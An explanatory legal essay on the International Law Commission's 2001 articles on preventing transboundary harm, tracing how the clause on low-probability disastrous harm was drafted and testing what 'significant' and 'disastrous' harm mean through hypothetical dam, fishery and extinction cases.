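# Low-probability disastrous harm in the International Law Commission's definition of transboundary risk

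## The prevention articles and the duties that risk triggers

A factory, dam or reactor in one state can injure people in another, and international law places duties on the first state before anything has gone wrong. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that codifies international law, adopted nineteen articles (the prevention articles) setting out those duties for hazardous activities. They apply only to activities that carry a certain kind of risk. Article 2(a) of the ILC's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) says this risk includes a high probability of "significant" harm in another state, as well as "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The low-probability clause covers activities that will probably never cause an accident but would be ruinous if they did.

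An activity outside the definition triggers none of the specific duties. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a similar threshold under general international law in 2015, when it decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan River. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Commission's former special rapporteur, who prepared its drafts on the subject, recounts the result. The Court found no risk of significant transboundary harm in Nicaragua's dredging of the river, so Nicaragua owed its neighbour no environmental impact assessment, notification or consultation. The Court held Costa Rica in breach for building a road along the same river without first carrying out an assessment. Neither state had proved that the other's project caused significant harm.

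### The Commission and its texts

The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's thirty-four members. They are lawyers, described in a phrase quoted by Yönt (2021) in *UN General Assembly Elects International Law Commission Members* as "persons of recognized competence in international law", and they sit as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Their statute gives them two tasks, codification and progressive development. According to the International Law Commission's *About the Commission*, codification means writing down more precisely the rules that states already follow, while progressive development means drafting for subjects on which there is still little law. Most topics involve some of both, in varying proportions.

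An ILC article is a numbered provision in the style of a treaty. The prevention articles begin with the words "The States Parties" because the Commission wrote them as a framework convention that governments could later adopt. The General Assembly took note of the articles, but they are not a treaty. Still, Bordin (2014) observes in *Reflections of Customary International Law* that courts and governments increasingly invoke the Commission's drafts as reflections of custom.

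The Commission adopted the articles together with a commentary that explains each provision paragraph by paragraph. Readers need the commentary because the articles are terse. Article 3, which contains the central duty of prevention, is one sentence long, and the commentary on it has eighteen paragraphs.

### The older rule against harming other states

The idea that a state must answer for what goes on in its territory predates Article 3, which the International Law Commission based on an old Latin maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use what is yours so as not to injure what is another's). In the Trail Smelter case, arbitrators applied the same idea to fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the State of Washington, and they required the smelter to stop causing damage there. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ stated more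 broadly that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

The best-known wording of the rule is Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments agreed on at the UN's 1972 conference on the environment. States may exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, but they must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of another state or of areas outside every state's jurisdiction. Governments repeated the rule in 1992 as Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration. The ICJ confirmed in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the rule had become part of international law. In July 2025, the court affirmed in a unanimous opinion on climate change that states have an "obligation to prevent significant damage to the environment", as UNRIC's *Climate* reported.

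The no-harm rule alone gives little practical help to a government that wants to comply. It specifies a result to avoid but not who must do what, or when. The International Law Commission set out to make the rule more specific. It concentrated on the period before any accident because compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroys.

### Four conditions

Article 1 limits the prevention articles to activities that meet four conditions:

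1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
2. Someone plans it or carries it out in a state's territory, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control.
3. It involves a risk of causing significant transboundary harm, in the sense of Article 2(a).
4. The harm would come about through the activity's physical consequences.

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant on a river, a few kilometres upstream of an international border. The plant's waste water would carry solvents across the border most days. Its storage tanks would probably never burst, but a burst could poison the water supply of a large city in the downstream state.

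The first condition excludes activities that international law prohibits, because the rules on state responsibility already deal with those. The International Law Commission wanted the downstream state to be able to demand precautions even when the plant is lawful. A downstream state that relies on the prevention articles may still argue later that international law prohibits the plant. If the upstream state neglects its duties, it may have to answer for the neglect, but the plant does not become unlawful as a result.

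The plant meets the second condition because it stands in the upstream state's territory, which the Commission treats as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The upstream state is therefore the "State of origin". A state can also have jurisdiction outside its territory, as it does over a ship on the high seas that flies its flag. "Control" covers a state that governs a place without any legal right to do so. The Commission's example was South Africa in Namibia, where the ICJ attached legal consequences to South Africa's physical control of the land although its title had lapsed.

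If the facts are as supposed, the plant meets the third condition in two ways. Harmful solvent levels downstream would be a likely and significant harm, and the tanks fall under the low-probability clause. "Harm" covers persons, property and the environment, and the downstream state becomes a "State likely to be affected". There may be several such states, and none needs to share a border with the State of origin. The harm must, however, occur in a place under some other state's jurisdiction or control, which includes a foreign oil platform on the high seas but not the open ocean around it. The prevention articles are therefore narrower than Stockholm Principle 21, which also protects areas beyond national jurisdiction. Pemmaraju records that in 1996 the Commission considered extending its work to the global commons, and that harm to them did not fit readily unless it also affected people,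 property or resources under some state's jurisdiction or control.

Poisoned water is a physical consequence, so the plant also meets the fourth condition. The Commission included that condition to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies.

Some had suggested annexing an amendable list of hazardous activities to the articles, which might have been simpler, but the International Law Commission declined. A list would probably be incomplete and would soon be outdated as technology changed, and in most cases the danger depends more on how and where people carry on an activity than on what kind of activity it is. The definition of risk therefore determines which activities the articles cover, though States may still draw up their own lists in regional agreements or national legislation.

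### From planning to operation

Article 3 requires the upstream state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across the border, or at least to minimize the risk of it. The International Law Commission gave prevention priority, so only where full prevention is impossible does the state fall back on reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point. The duty is one of due diligence, so compliance depends on the state's conduct, and the care required grows with the danger. Where a private company runs the plant, the state must enact and apply suitable rules, with some mechanism for monitoring.

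The specific duties attach only to activities that carry the defined risk, but nobody can tell whether the plant carries it without investigating. The Commission addressed this problem in paragraph 5 of its commentary on Article 3, which extends the duty of prevention to taking appropriate measures to identify risky activities and makes it a continuing duty. A government cannot avoid its obligations by remaining ignorant of what its companies are doing, but it does not have to study every workshop and warehouse. Some features are a warning in themselves, such as a site close to the border or the use of substances that treaties already list as hazardous.

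Once the plant falls within the definition, the company needs the state's permission to begin. Article 6 leaves the form of that authorization to each state. The requirement also applies to plants that were running before the state took on these obligations, though the International Law Commission accepted that their operators might need a suitable period to comply. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, the state must take appropriate action, including withdrawing the permit where necessary.

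Under Article 7, the state must base its permit decision on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. The company will usually prepare the assessment, following guidelines from the state. The International Law Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority to evaluate the company's work and would accept responsibility for the conclusions. The Commission left the detailed content to national law, but the assessment must at least evaluate the harm that might occur across the border, including harm to the environment as such. Even a thorough study of air and water quality would therefore be inadequate if it covered only the upstream side.

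If the assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, the upstream state must notify the downstream state and pass on the technical information behind the assessment. It must also wait up to six months for a reply before deciding on the permit. If either state requests it, the two must then consult in good faith about preventive measures and look for a solution that balances their interests equitably.

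If the upstream state concludes that there is no such risk and does not notify its neighbour, Article 11 allows the neighbour to request notification. The neighbour must have reasonable grounds to believe that the plant may endanger it, and must set them out in a documented explanation. The International Law Commission required more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" because a request can have serious consequences. If the upstream state still sees no risk, it must give documented reasons, and if those fail to satisfy its neighbour, the two must consult. During the consultations, the neighbour can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a suspension of the project for a reasonable period. It is easier to judge how much evidence makes a fear reasonable for a chemical plant, which can be compared with similar plants, than for a technology with no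 accident history.

The duties continue after the plant opens. Under Article 12, the two states exchange information relevant to preventing harm for as long as the plant runs, and sometimes after it closes. The International Law Commission cited nuclear waste as an example of a danger that outlasts the activity. New authorization is needed for a major change, such as added production capacity or the large-scale use of new technology, and for any change that turns a harmless plant into a hazardous one. The upstream state must also prepare contingency plans, and if an emergency occurs, it must alert its neighbour without delay by the fastest means it has.

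Both states must also give the public likely to be affected relevant information about the plant and its dangers, and find out their views. Residents of the downstream state must have access to the upstream state's courts and procedures without discrimination based on nationality, residence or where the injury might occur. The upstream state may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. The International Law Commission had in mind at least a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of possible harm.

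### No veto for the neighbour

The downstream state cannot use these duties to stop the plant. Under Article 9, if consultations fail, the upstream state may go ahead, although it must take its neighbour's interests into account and its neighbour keeps whatever legal rights it has. The International Law Commission chose this rule deliberately. The articles cover lawful activities that usually matter to a country's economic development, and if the State of origin needed its neighbour's agreement, the neighbour could block a project by refusing. The Commission recalled the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal noted that a state acting in bad faith might paralyse genuine negotiations.

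Uruguay authorized pulp mills on the River Uruguay, its boundary with Argentina, without first informing and engaging Argentina as a 1975 treaty between them required. The ICJ ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones, and that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. As Pemmaraju reads the judgment, Argentina had a right to good-faith negotiation but no veto, and Uruguay could proceed at its own risk.

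The prevention articles do not give any court or tribunal compulsory jurisdiction. According to Pemmaraju, many members of the Commission opposed compulsory dispute settlement, but there was general agreement on compulsory fact-finding, since such disputes tend to depend on evidence about the size of a risk. Under Article 19, if the two states cannot agree within six months on a way to settle their dispute, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. The states must consider the commission's findings and recommendations in good faith but are not bound by them.

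## How the low-probability clause was drafted, 1988 to 2001

Article 2(a) took thirteen years to reach its final wording, and the first version had no low-probability clause. The Commission was then working on the wider question, assigned by the General Assembly in the 1970s, of who should pay when a lawful activity in one state causes injury in another. In 1988 Julio Barboza, the Argentine lawyer serving as special rapporteur, proposed limiting the whole draft to activities that create an "appreciable risk" of transboundary injury. A state's duties to prevent harm and to make good the damage would both depend on that risk.

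Barboza (1989), in *Fifth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, explained why he had wanted to limit liability. Without a limit, states might have to compensate for any transboundary injury, even one caused by an isolated act with no dangerous activity behind it. He thought this "absolute" liability required more solidarity than states had. Risk also justified making someone pay, because whoever starts a dangerous activity creates the danger and normally profits from it. They can therefore fairly bear the cost if the danger materializes, even if nobody made a mistake.

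The 1988 definition measured risk mainly by likelihood. The draft article referred to things "highly likely" to cause injury, and Barboza's accompanying report described "a greater than normal likelihood of causing transboundary injury". According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2074th meeting* (1988), the Irish member Hayes quoted Barboza's phrase as a sign that the articles would apply too narrowly. Read literally, the test might have excluded a well-run nuclear reactor, which is known to be dangerous but is unlikely to injure a neighbouring country in any given year.

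### The objections of 1988

The Commission debated the proposal in May and July 1988 and split over it. Ahmed Mahiou of Algeria defended risk as the basis of the draft. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2048th meeting* (1988) reports his argument that the subject had been on the agenda for ten years and there was no point in continuing to explore a field as broad as liability. He said risk would give the subject a sharper focus, and most cross-border harm came from dangerous activities anyway. Prince Ajibola of Nigeria thought risk had no place in the draft, because what mattered was whether a state's act had caused harm. Stanislaw Pawlak of Poland wanted to remove risk from the article on scope.

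One of the objections closely matches the later clause. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2047th meeting* (1988) reports that on 18 May Shi Jiuyong of China argued that a liability regime based on risk would miss some activities that caused grave harm, because an activity can involve only a slight risk and still cause very serious damage. He said that several members had already noted this, but he did not name them. The next day Edilbert Razafindralambo of Madagascar said that earlier speakers had made a similar point, that significant harm sometimes occurred where the risk had seemed minimal or non-existent. He disagreed with them, arguing that there was no harm without risk and that developing countries needed the concept of risk as protection against foreign companies that had promised them a safe plant.

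When Barboza added the clause a year later, he credited "comments made in the debates" without saying whose. Shi's speech is good evidence of what those comments were and why members made them. Shi was concerned with compensation. The 1988 draft could have left a state that suffered a disaster without a claim because the disaster had been improbable.

Alan Beesley of Canada raised a different problem in July. He said that many of the worst catastrophes could arise where people had little awareness of the danger beforehand. He mentioned the Titanic, which was supposed to be unsinkable, and the mercury emissions into Minamata Bay in Japan, which people had thought harmless. He also found the line between appreciable and lesser risks arbitrary, since a victim suffers just as much on either side of it. Mahiou supported Barboza but had a similar worry about hidden risks, and asked whether the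 affected state alone should bear a major injury that no one could have foreseen.

Shi's objection and Beesley's call for different remedies. Engineers can recognize in advance that a reactor has a small chance of a major accident, and a definition can be widened to include such risks. A duty to prevent a danger that nobody has noticed is much harder to write. Bernhard Graefrath of East Germany drew attention to a model that dealt with such dangers through compensation instead. Legal experts advising the World Commission on Environment and Development, a UN-backed inquiry of the 1980s, had proposed that states ensure compensation for substantial harm even from activities not known to be harmful when they began.

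Leonardo Díaz González of Venezuela, who chaired the Commission that year, wanted to limit the draft to the most dangerous activities. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2075th meeting* (1988), he proposed replacing "appreciable" with "exceptional" and recommended a definition of ultra-hazardous activities that the American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers, had published in 1938. It covered uncommon activities that remain dangerous even with the utmost precautions, and he thought it fitted nuclear and space activities perfectly. Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao of India, who later became special rapporteur and wrote the 2023 account of the articles, also distinguished such activities from others. For most activities, he said, preventive measures should not cost more than the activity was worth. He considered the situation "entirely different" where there was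 a risk of massive disasters like the recent ones at Bhopal and Chernobyl, and said that such dangers should be managed internationally, including through relief and assistance.

### Austria's distinction

Governments discussed the matter that autumn in the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions. On 2 November 1988 Austria's representative, Helmut Tuerck, argued that the Commission had put two different situations under one heading. Barboza quoted the statement at length in his next report to illustrate the reluctance to accept risk as the limit of the draft.

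The first situation Austria described was a hazardous activity that does neighbouring states no harm in normal operation but could have "disastrous consequences in case of accident". Liability needs to cover only the accident, and Austria thought it should be strict, with no exceptions. Austria described this liability as a premium that the state pays in return for other states' tolerance of the activity.

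The other situation was long-range pollution, in which accidents play a minor part. Factories, power stations, cars and heated houses all do harm in ordinary use, and the damage from these many sources accumulates. States had long accepted such emissions because every state produced them and nobody understood the consequences well. Austria concluded that, for these cases, the draft needed liability for harm from normal operation as well as liability for risk.

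The two halves of the later definition resemble Austria's two situations, and Austria used the word "disastrous" in its statement five months before Barboza did. This may not be a coincidence, but Barboza did not name Austria as the source of the clause. Austria was also discussing who should pay after the event, whereas Barboza's version of the clause set a condition for precautions beforehand.

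### The clause appears, 1989

By April 1989 Barboza no longer limited the whole draft to risky activities. He kept that limit for prevention, because a state can hardly be asked to take precautions against an activity with no dangerous characteristics. His new Article 1 covered activities that "cause, or create the risk of causing" transboundary injury, so the draft would apply to an activity that caused such injury even if no one had thought it risky. Gudmundur Eiriksson of Iceland had suggested much the same arrangement in May 1988. He wanted the articles to cover both risky activities and others that cause harm, but to impose duties of prevention only for the risky ones.

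Article 2(a) now said that "appreciable risk" included both "the low probability of very considerable (disastrous) transboundary injury" and a strong likelihood of "minor appreciable injury". Barboza explained the first half in one sentence, saying that he was accommodating comments that the draft should include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous injury. He would accept "very considerable", "disastrous" or even "catastrophic", as long as the word conveyed great magnitude. He treated these terms as interchangeable, which matters when lawyers look for a precise meaning in "disastrous".

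He said that "minor appreciable injury" could be minor but still had to be appreciable. One activity could satisfy both halves. His example was nuclear power, which he said posed a high risk of ongoing injury in normal operation and a low risk of disastrous accidents.

The rest of the 1989 definition did not fit the new clause well. It still described risk as arising from the use of "things" whose physical properties made them "likely to cause transboundary injury throughout the process", but a rare accident is not likely in the ordinary sense. Barboza could reconcile the two only by considering an activity over its whole life. He did so, writing that in a risky activity it was virtually certain that some appreciable injury might occur within a given period. The final articles do not mention a period, so they leave open whether a "low probability" means low per year or low over an activity's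 lifetime.

The word "things" had already drawn criticism. César Sepúlveda Gutiérrez of Mexico had warned in 1988 that it would exclude operations and experiments that could seriously harm other states, and Hayes had objected that it left out activities involving no things. The definition also applied "notwithstanding any precautions", a phrase that Barboza included because under liability for risk it makes no difference how careful anyone was. The final articles hold a state to a standard of care, and they omit both that phrase and the word "things".

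A further condition in 1989 limited the clause to risks that a person could identify "through a simple examination of the activity and the substances involved". The condition applied to both halves of the definition, so a low probability of disaster counted only if the danger was fairly obvious. Beesley's hidden catastrophes therefore remained outside the duty of prevention, though the state of origin might still have to negotiate compensation if one occurred.

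### A definition from a European code, 1990

The 1989 text placed two very different dangers under the word "risk" without explaining what they had in common. In March 1990, Barboza (1990), in *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, explained the connection by defining risk as the "combined effect" of the probability of an undesirable event and its magnitude. The definition came from a draft code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes shared between countries, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe was preparing and adopted later that year.

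The code defined risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, whereas in everyday speech a risky activity is often simply one that is likely to go wrong. For example, a chemical plant on a border river might leak a little solvent most weeks, while its storage tanks have a one in ten thousand chance of bursting in a given year. If a burst would poison a city's water, the tanks may pose as great a risk as the far more likely leaks, or a greater one. The definition requires anyone deciding how large the risk is to consider both factors first, but not to multiply them.

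Barboza's proposed definition covered two cases: a higher than normal probability of harm that was no more than appreciable or significant, and a "low or very low probability" of harm on a disastrous scale. The words "higher than normal" came from his 1988 test, which now applied only to the first case. "Very low" was new, and it appears in the body of the report but not in the draft article at the end, which has only "low probability". Barboza did not explain the difference, and "very low" did not return in the Commission's later texts. He wrote both versions in the same document and gave no sign that he meant to change anything, so the omission is weak evidence that he decided to exclude very small probabilities.

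He also separated two meanings of "appreciable". Until then, an appreciable risk had been both larger than normal and easy to perceive. In 1990 he proposed dropping the second meaning from the definition because a list of dangerous substances would put operators on notice instead. He still did not think that hidden dangers should count.

### Why there is no list of activities

Some members and governments had asked for a list from the start because a state that accepts new obligations wants to know which of its industries they affect. Graefrath pointed out that many treaties on transport and the environment already defined their scope by listing toxic or dangerous materials, and that periodic review could fill the inevitable gaps. Husain Al-Baharna of Bahrain dismissed the arguments against a list as theoretical.

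Barboza declined to draw up a list of hazardous activities in 1988. Shi, who had once favoured a list, summarized Barboza's reasons and accepted them: danger is relative, new hazardous activities keep emerging, and a general framework serves a different purpose from rules for a particular industry. Hayes called a list undesirable and impossible. Sepúlveda Gutiérrez was content to leave the list out of the articles if the commentary gave as many examples as possible.

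Two years later Barboza tried a compromise. He granted that a list had the "incomparable advantage" of defining the scope precisely, and he modelled his on the Council of Europe's draft rules on compensation for environmental damage, which listed dangerous substances instead of activities. His version covered anyone who handled, stored, produced or transported such substances, including explosives, carcinogens and toxic materials. He added the release of dangerous genetically altered organisms or micro-organisms, and technologies that produce hazardous radiation. An operator who handled something on the list would know that the articles might apply, so no one would need to ask whether the danger was obvious.

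The list was supposed to replace the judgment of whether there was a significant risk of transboundary harm, but someone would still have to make that judgment in each case. Barboza observed that an explosives factory far from any border endangers the people living nearby but would not appear to threaten another country. By contrast, 200,000 tons of petroleum are dangerous when a ship carries them, because ships can be wrecked near a coast. He also did not intend the list to be exhaustive, since unlisted substances might have the same effects as listed ones.

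The Commission did not adopt the scheme, and the reasons in its 2001 commentary are close to those Barboza gave in 1988. Without a list, the articles' coverage depends more on the definition of risk. Under a list like Barboza's, the articles would have applied mainly to materials and organisms that experts recognized as dangerous in 1990. Under the general definition, a state cannot avoid the articles simply because its new technology is unlisted, but if two states disagree about whether the technology is covered, they have no list to settle the question.

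### Prevention without liability, 1996 to 2001

In 1996 a working group of the Commission produced a full draft that still covered both prevention and compensation. By then the definition was much shorter and no longer mentioned "things", a simple examination or precautions. It defined the whole phrase "risk of causing significant transboundary harm", which "encompasses" a low probability of "disastrous harm" and a high probability of "other significant harm". The Commission later explained in its commentary that it preferred to define the phrase as a unit because risk and harm are interrelated. The second half no longer included the word "minor", and "significant" had replaced Barboza's original threshold word, "appreciable".

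The 1996 draft also contained a second category, in square brackets because the group had not agreed on it. It covered activities that involve no such risk but nonetheless cause significant harm, an idea Eiriksson had expressed in almost the same words in 1988.

In 1997 the Commission divided the subject into prevention and liability, which it considered related but distinct, and decided to finish prevention first. It appointed Rao as special rapporteur for prevention and in 1998 adopted a set of articles on first reading, a provisional text on which governments could comment. The articles kept the 1996 definition of risk unchanged but dropped the bracketed category. Rao (1999) kept the subject's old title for his *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences*, adding in parentheses that the report concerned the prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities.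 He began with questions the Commission had raised in 1998.

The division changed the effect of the low-probability clause without altering its wording. Under the 1989 draft, an activity that fell outside the definition of risk was exempt from the duties of prevention, but if it caused appreciable injury, the state of origin still had to negotiate compensation. After 1997, an activity that fell outside the definition was not covered by the articles at all, and states had to decide whether it was covered before any harm occurred. Shi had complained that the victims of an improbable disaster might go uncompensated. The clause that addressed his complaint now entitles a neighbouring state to notification and consultation before any disaster occurs, but it does not guarantee compensation. The Commission dealt with compensation in a separate set of principles, adopted in 2006.

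The definition changed once more before the Commission adopted the articles in 2001:

| Text | Linking words | Low-probability half | High-probability half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, Barboza's fourth report | none | none | things "highly likely" to cause injury |
| 1989, Barboza's fifth report | "includes both" | "very considerable (disastrous) transboundary injury" | "minor appreciable injury" |
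| 1990, draft article in Barboza's sixth report | "either ... or" | "very considerable" or "disastrous" harm | "higher than normal probability" of minor but appreciable or significant harm |
| 1996, Working Group | "encompasses" | "disastrous harm" | "other significant harm" |
| 1998, first reading | "encompasses" | "disastrous harm" | "other significant harm" |
| 2001, final text | "includes risks taking the form of" | "disastrous transboundary harm" | "significant transboundary harm" |

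The commentary explains one of the 2001 changes. It says the word "includes" is meant to show that the definition provides a spectrum, which the two halves do not exhaust. "Encompasses" could also have meant this, but "includes risks taking the form of" makes it harder to argue that a moderate probability of very serious harm falls between the two halves and is therefore not covered.

The Commission also moved the high-probability half of the definition from second place, where it had been in 1998, to first. The commentary gives no reason for the change, and its own paraphrase of the definition keeps the 1998 order. Nothing in the structure of the sentence makes the low-probability half, which now comes second, a lesser kind of risk.

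The removal of "other" is also unexplained, but it closed a gap. The 1998 definition of risk covered a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of "other" significant harm. Read literally, it left out a high probability of disastrous harm. The 2001 text includes that case, because any disastrous harm is also significant.

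## What counts as significant harm and as disastrous harm

Under Article 2(a), a highly probable harm only has to be "significant", but an improbable one has to be "disastrous". The Commission explained "significant" in four paragraphs of commentary but did not define "disastrous".

### Significant harm

The International Law Commission described "significant" harm as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment in another state, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards.

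In the example of the chemical plant on the border river, a laboratory downstream may detect traces of solvent in the water at concentrations too low to hurt anyone. The downstream state has then suffered no significant harm. If the concentration rises until fish die or the waterworks has to install new filters, that state can document a real loss. It does not have to show that anyone died or that an industry collapsed.

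Some threshold is necessary because air and water cross borders, and every state affects its neighbours in the course of ordinary life. The Commission considered these mutual impacts tolerable if they are less than "significant".

Measurement can establish how large an effect is, but the Commission accepted that deciding whether it is significant also involves a "value determination", which depends on the circumstances and the period. Its example was the loss of a resource that people did not yet value much, perhaps because scientists had not yet understood its importance. People might regard the same loss as significant some years later. In 1950, for instance, few governments would have complained that a neighbour's canal had dried out one of their marshes, but many would now because they know that marshes hold back floods and shelter young fish.

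Two governments can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a harm is significant. The Commission expected such disagreements to be limited because it thought the question involved "more factual considerations than legal determination". But it conceded that "significant" was ambiguous and that states would have to apply the term case by case.

### "Serious", "substantial" and "appreciable"

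The International Law Commission cited two arbitral awards to support a threshold of harm. The Trail Smelter award referred to "serious" consequences, and the Lake Lanoux award used "seriously" (*gravement* in French). Both words set a higher bar than "significant" as the Commission explained it. The awards are therefore good authority that a threshold exists, but they do not show that it is as low as the Commission set it. The Commission also noted that treaties variously use "significant", "serious" and "substantial".

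Lawyers in the 1980s did not agree on how to rank the words "appreciable", "significant" and "substantial". *The Definition of Thresholds of Tolerance for Transboundary Environmental Injury* (1990) collects their definitions. Stephen Schwebel, then the Commission's special rapporteur on international rivers, used "significant" and "substantial" in the sense of "serious". Stephen McCaffrey, a later rapporteur on the same subject, considered "appreciable" harm to be significant, in the sense of not trivial, but less than "substantial". The legal experts advising the World Commission on Environment and Development equated "substantial" with "significant" and "not minor". Barboza preferred "appreciable" because he placed it below "significant", "important" and "substantial".

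Governments also disagreed, because they expected a lower threshold to expose them to more claims. In the General Assembly's 1989 debate, Australia, Canada and Ireland supported "appreciable", while Brazil, Greece, Japan and the United States wanted "significant". The United States would accept "appreciable" in rules about rivers, where it could roughly estimate the stakes, but not in rules about general liability, where the imprecision might lead to "potentially enormous liability". Bahrain argued that the rules should cover every harm.

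The threshold hardly changed in substance when the Commission replaced "appreciable" with "significant", although Barboza ranked "significant" higher and some states had wanted the stronger word. In 1982 Schwebel had defined "appreciable" harm as an impact of some consequence, for example on public health, industry, agriculture or the environment, but not necessarily a grave one. The 2001 commentary describes "significant" harm in much the same way. *The Definition of Thresholds of Tolerance for Transboundary Environmental Injury* had suggested in 1990 that the word "significant" be used with Schwebel's definition of "appreciable".

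### The undefined word "disastrous"

Neither Article 2 nor its commentary defines "disastrous". Barboza treated the word as interchangeable with "very considerable" and "catastrophic", so its drafting history establishes only that the harm must be of great magnitude.

The International Law Commission described ultra-hazardous activities as those whose danger rarely materializes but might, if it did, assume "grave (more than significant, serious or substantial) proportions". It also wrote that a low probability of disastrous harm is "normally the characteristic" of such activities. Together, these statements suggest a scale of harm that rises from detectable to significant, then to serious or substantial, and finally to grave or disastrous.

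The scale is only a rough guide. The word "normally" implies that an activity may carry a risk of disaster without being ultra-hazardous, so "grave" is not a definition of "disastrous". The Commission also used these adjectives inconsistently. It translated the *gravement* of the Lake Lanoux award as "seriously", yet ranked "grave" above "serious" when describing ultra-hazardous activities.

In the draft commentary it circulated in June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) included another sentence about ultra-hazardous activities, stating that the articles clearly covered even "an exceptionally high level of danger". The final commentary omits this sentence, probably without changing the meaning, because the sentence before it already includes every hazardous or ultra-hazardous activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm.

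The Commission's examples help clarify what it meant by "disastrous" more than its adjectives do. It mentioned nuclear and outer space activities as ultra-hazardous activities that mostly have their own special rules. In another passage, it observed that a stockpile of weapons carries "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure" because the contents can explode or burn. An exploding arms depot can destroy a town, but it would not normally endanger a whole country. The phrase is therefore hard to reconcile with a reading that reserves "disastrous" for national or global catastrophes, although it is only slight evidence because the Commission was discussing physical properties, not the scale of harm.

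Disastrous harm must therefore be well above serious harm, and the destruction of a town probably qualifies. Neither Article 2 nor its commentary sets a threshold in deaths, area or money.

### The 2016 definition of "disaster"

Fifteen years later, the Commission did define the related noun. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) deal with relief for victims and with reducing the risk of disasters, whether or not the harm crosses a border. Their Article 3(a) defines a disaster in two steps:

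1. A calamitous event, or a series of events, must cause at least one of four outcomes: deaths on a wide scale, severe suffering and distress, the displacement of large numbers of people, or extensive damage to property or the environment.
2. That outcome must seriously disrupt the functioning of society.

Both steps exclude some large events. A powerful mid-ocean earthquake fails the first step if it harms nobody, and an event that causes vast material damage fails the second if society carries on much as before. The Commission wanted a high threshold to exclude political and economic crises. It included slow events such as drought and sea-level rise, and series of small floods or landslides that together amount to a calamity. An event that had the potential to seriously disrupt society still meets the definition even if society was well prepared for it.

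There are good reasons to be cautious about using this definition of "disaster" to interpret the low-probability clause. The Commission wrote the definition "solely for the purposes of the draft articles" of 2016. It knew of the prevention articles, since it modelled part of its definition of an "affected State" on their Article 2(d), but it did not connect "disaster" with "disastrous".

The two texts also differ in the harm they cover. Under the 2016 articles, environmental damage matters only through its effect on people, because the purpose is to meet people's essential needs. The prevention articles define harm to include harm to the environment itself. If lawyers applied the 2016 definition to the prevention articles, an accident that wiped out the wildlife of an uninhabited foreign island would not count as disastrous, although nothing in the prevention articles requires excluding it.

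Governments may yet change the 2016 wording. The United Nations has convened a conference in Manila, from 25 January to 12 February 2027, to negotiate a treaty based on the 2016 articles. The United Nations' *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* reports that several delegations called in 2025 for clearer definitions, especially of "disaster". The United Kingdom proposed adding that neither an armed conflict nor a political or economic crisis is "in itself" a disaster, and reserved its position on the rest of the definition. Cameroon, Palau and the United States submitted proposals after the conference's preparatory committee met, according to the United Nations' *Proposals for amendments*.

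In its *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons*, China objected that the 2016 definition does not specify who decides whether an event seriously disrupts society, or how. The low-probability clause in the prevention articles has the same gap. The State of origin first judges whether a possible harm would be disastrous, and its neighbour can dispute that judgment, but they have no agreed test to apply.

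### A dam, a fishery and human extinction

These texts and examples suggest four possible tests of disastrous harm: the number of deaths, the area affected, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether it disrupts a society. The table applies them to three imagined cases. In the first, a dam fails and the flood kills 5,000 people across the border. In the second, pollution from one state slowly destroys the fish stock of a lake it shares with another. In the third, an activity in one state kills every human being.

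| Test | Dam failure | Loss of the fishery | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5,000 | few or none | everyone |
| Area | one valley | a lake and the towns around it | the whole world |
| Irreversibility | the deaths are permanent, but survivors can rebuild | depends on whether the stock can recover | complete |
| Disruption of a society | severe in the valley, perhaps slight in a large country | gradual, but severe where towns live from fishing | complete |

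The dam failure is disastrous on any sensible reading. In 1988 Rao gave Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in one city, as an example of a "massive disaster". He said this before the low-probability clause existed, but it shows the scale of accident that members of the Commission had in mind. His other example, Chernobyl, killed far fewer people at first but contaminated a wide area and forced mass evacuations. A high death toll therefore seems to be enough to make harm disastrous, but it doesn't seem to be required.

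The disruption test gives a less certain answer for the dam. A flood that kills 5,000 people could paralyse a small country, while most people in a very large one would go on with their lives. The 2016 definition does not specify whether "society" means the valley or the nation. If it meant the nation, the same flood could be a disaster in one country and not in another, and the prevention articles would, strangely, give a large country less protection against the same loss of life.

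Losing the fishery is clearly significant harm because it damages an industry and a natural resource, but it is the hardest of the three cases to classify as disastrous. Under the 2016 definition, a slow decline could still be a disaster if it seriously disrupted society by forcing many people from their homes or causing great suffering. If people in the fishing towns found other work, the loss would not be a disaster, even if the fish never returned.

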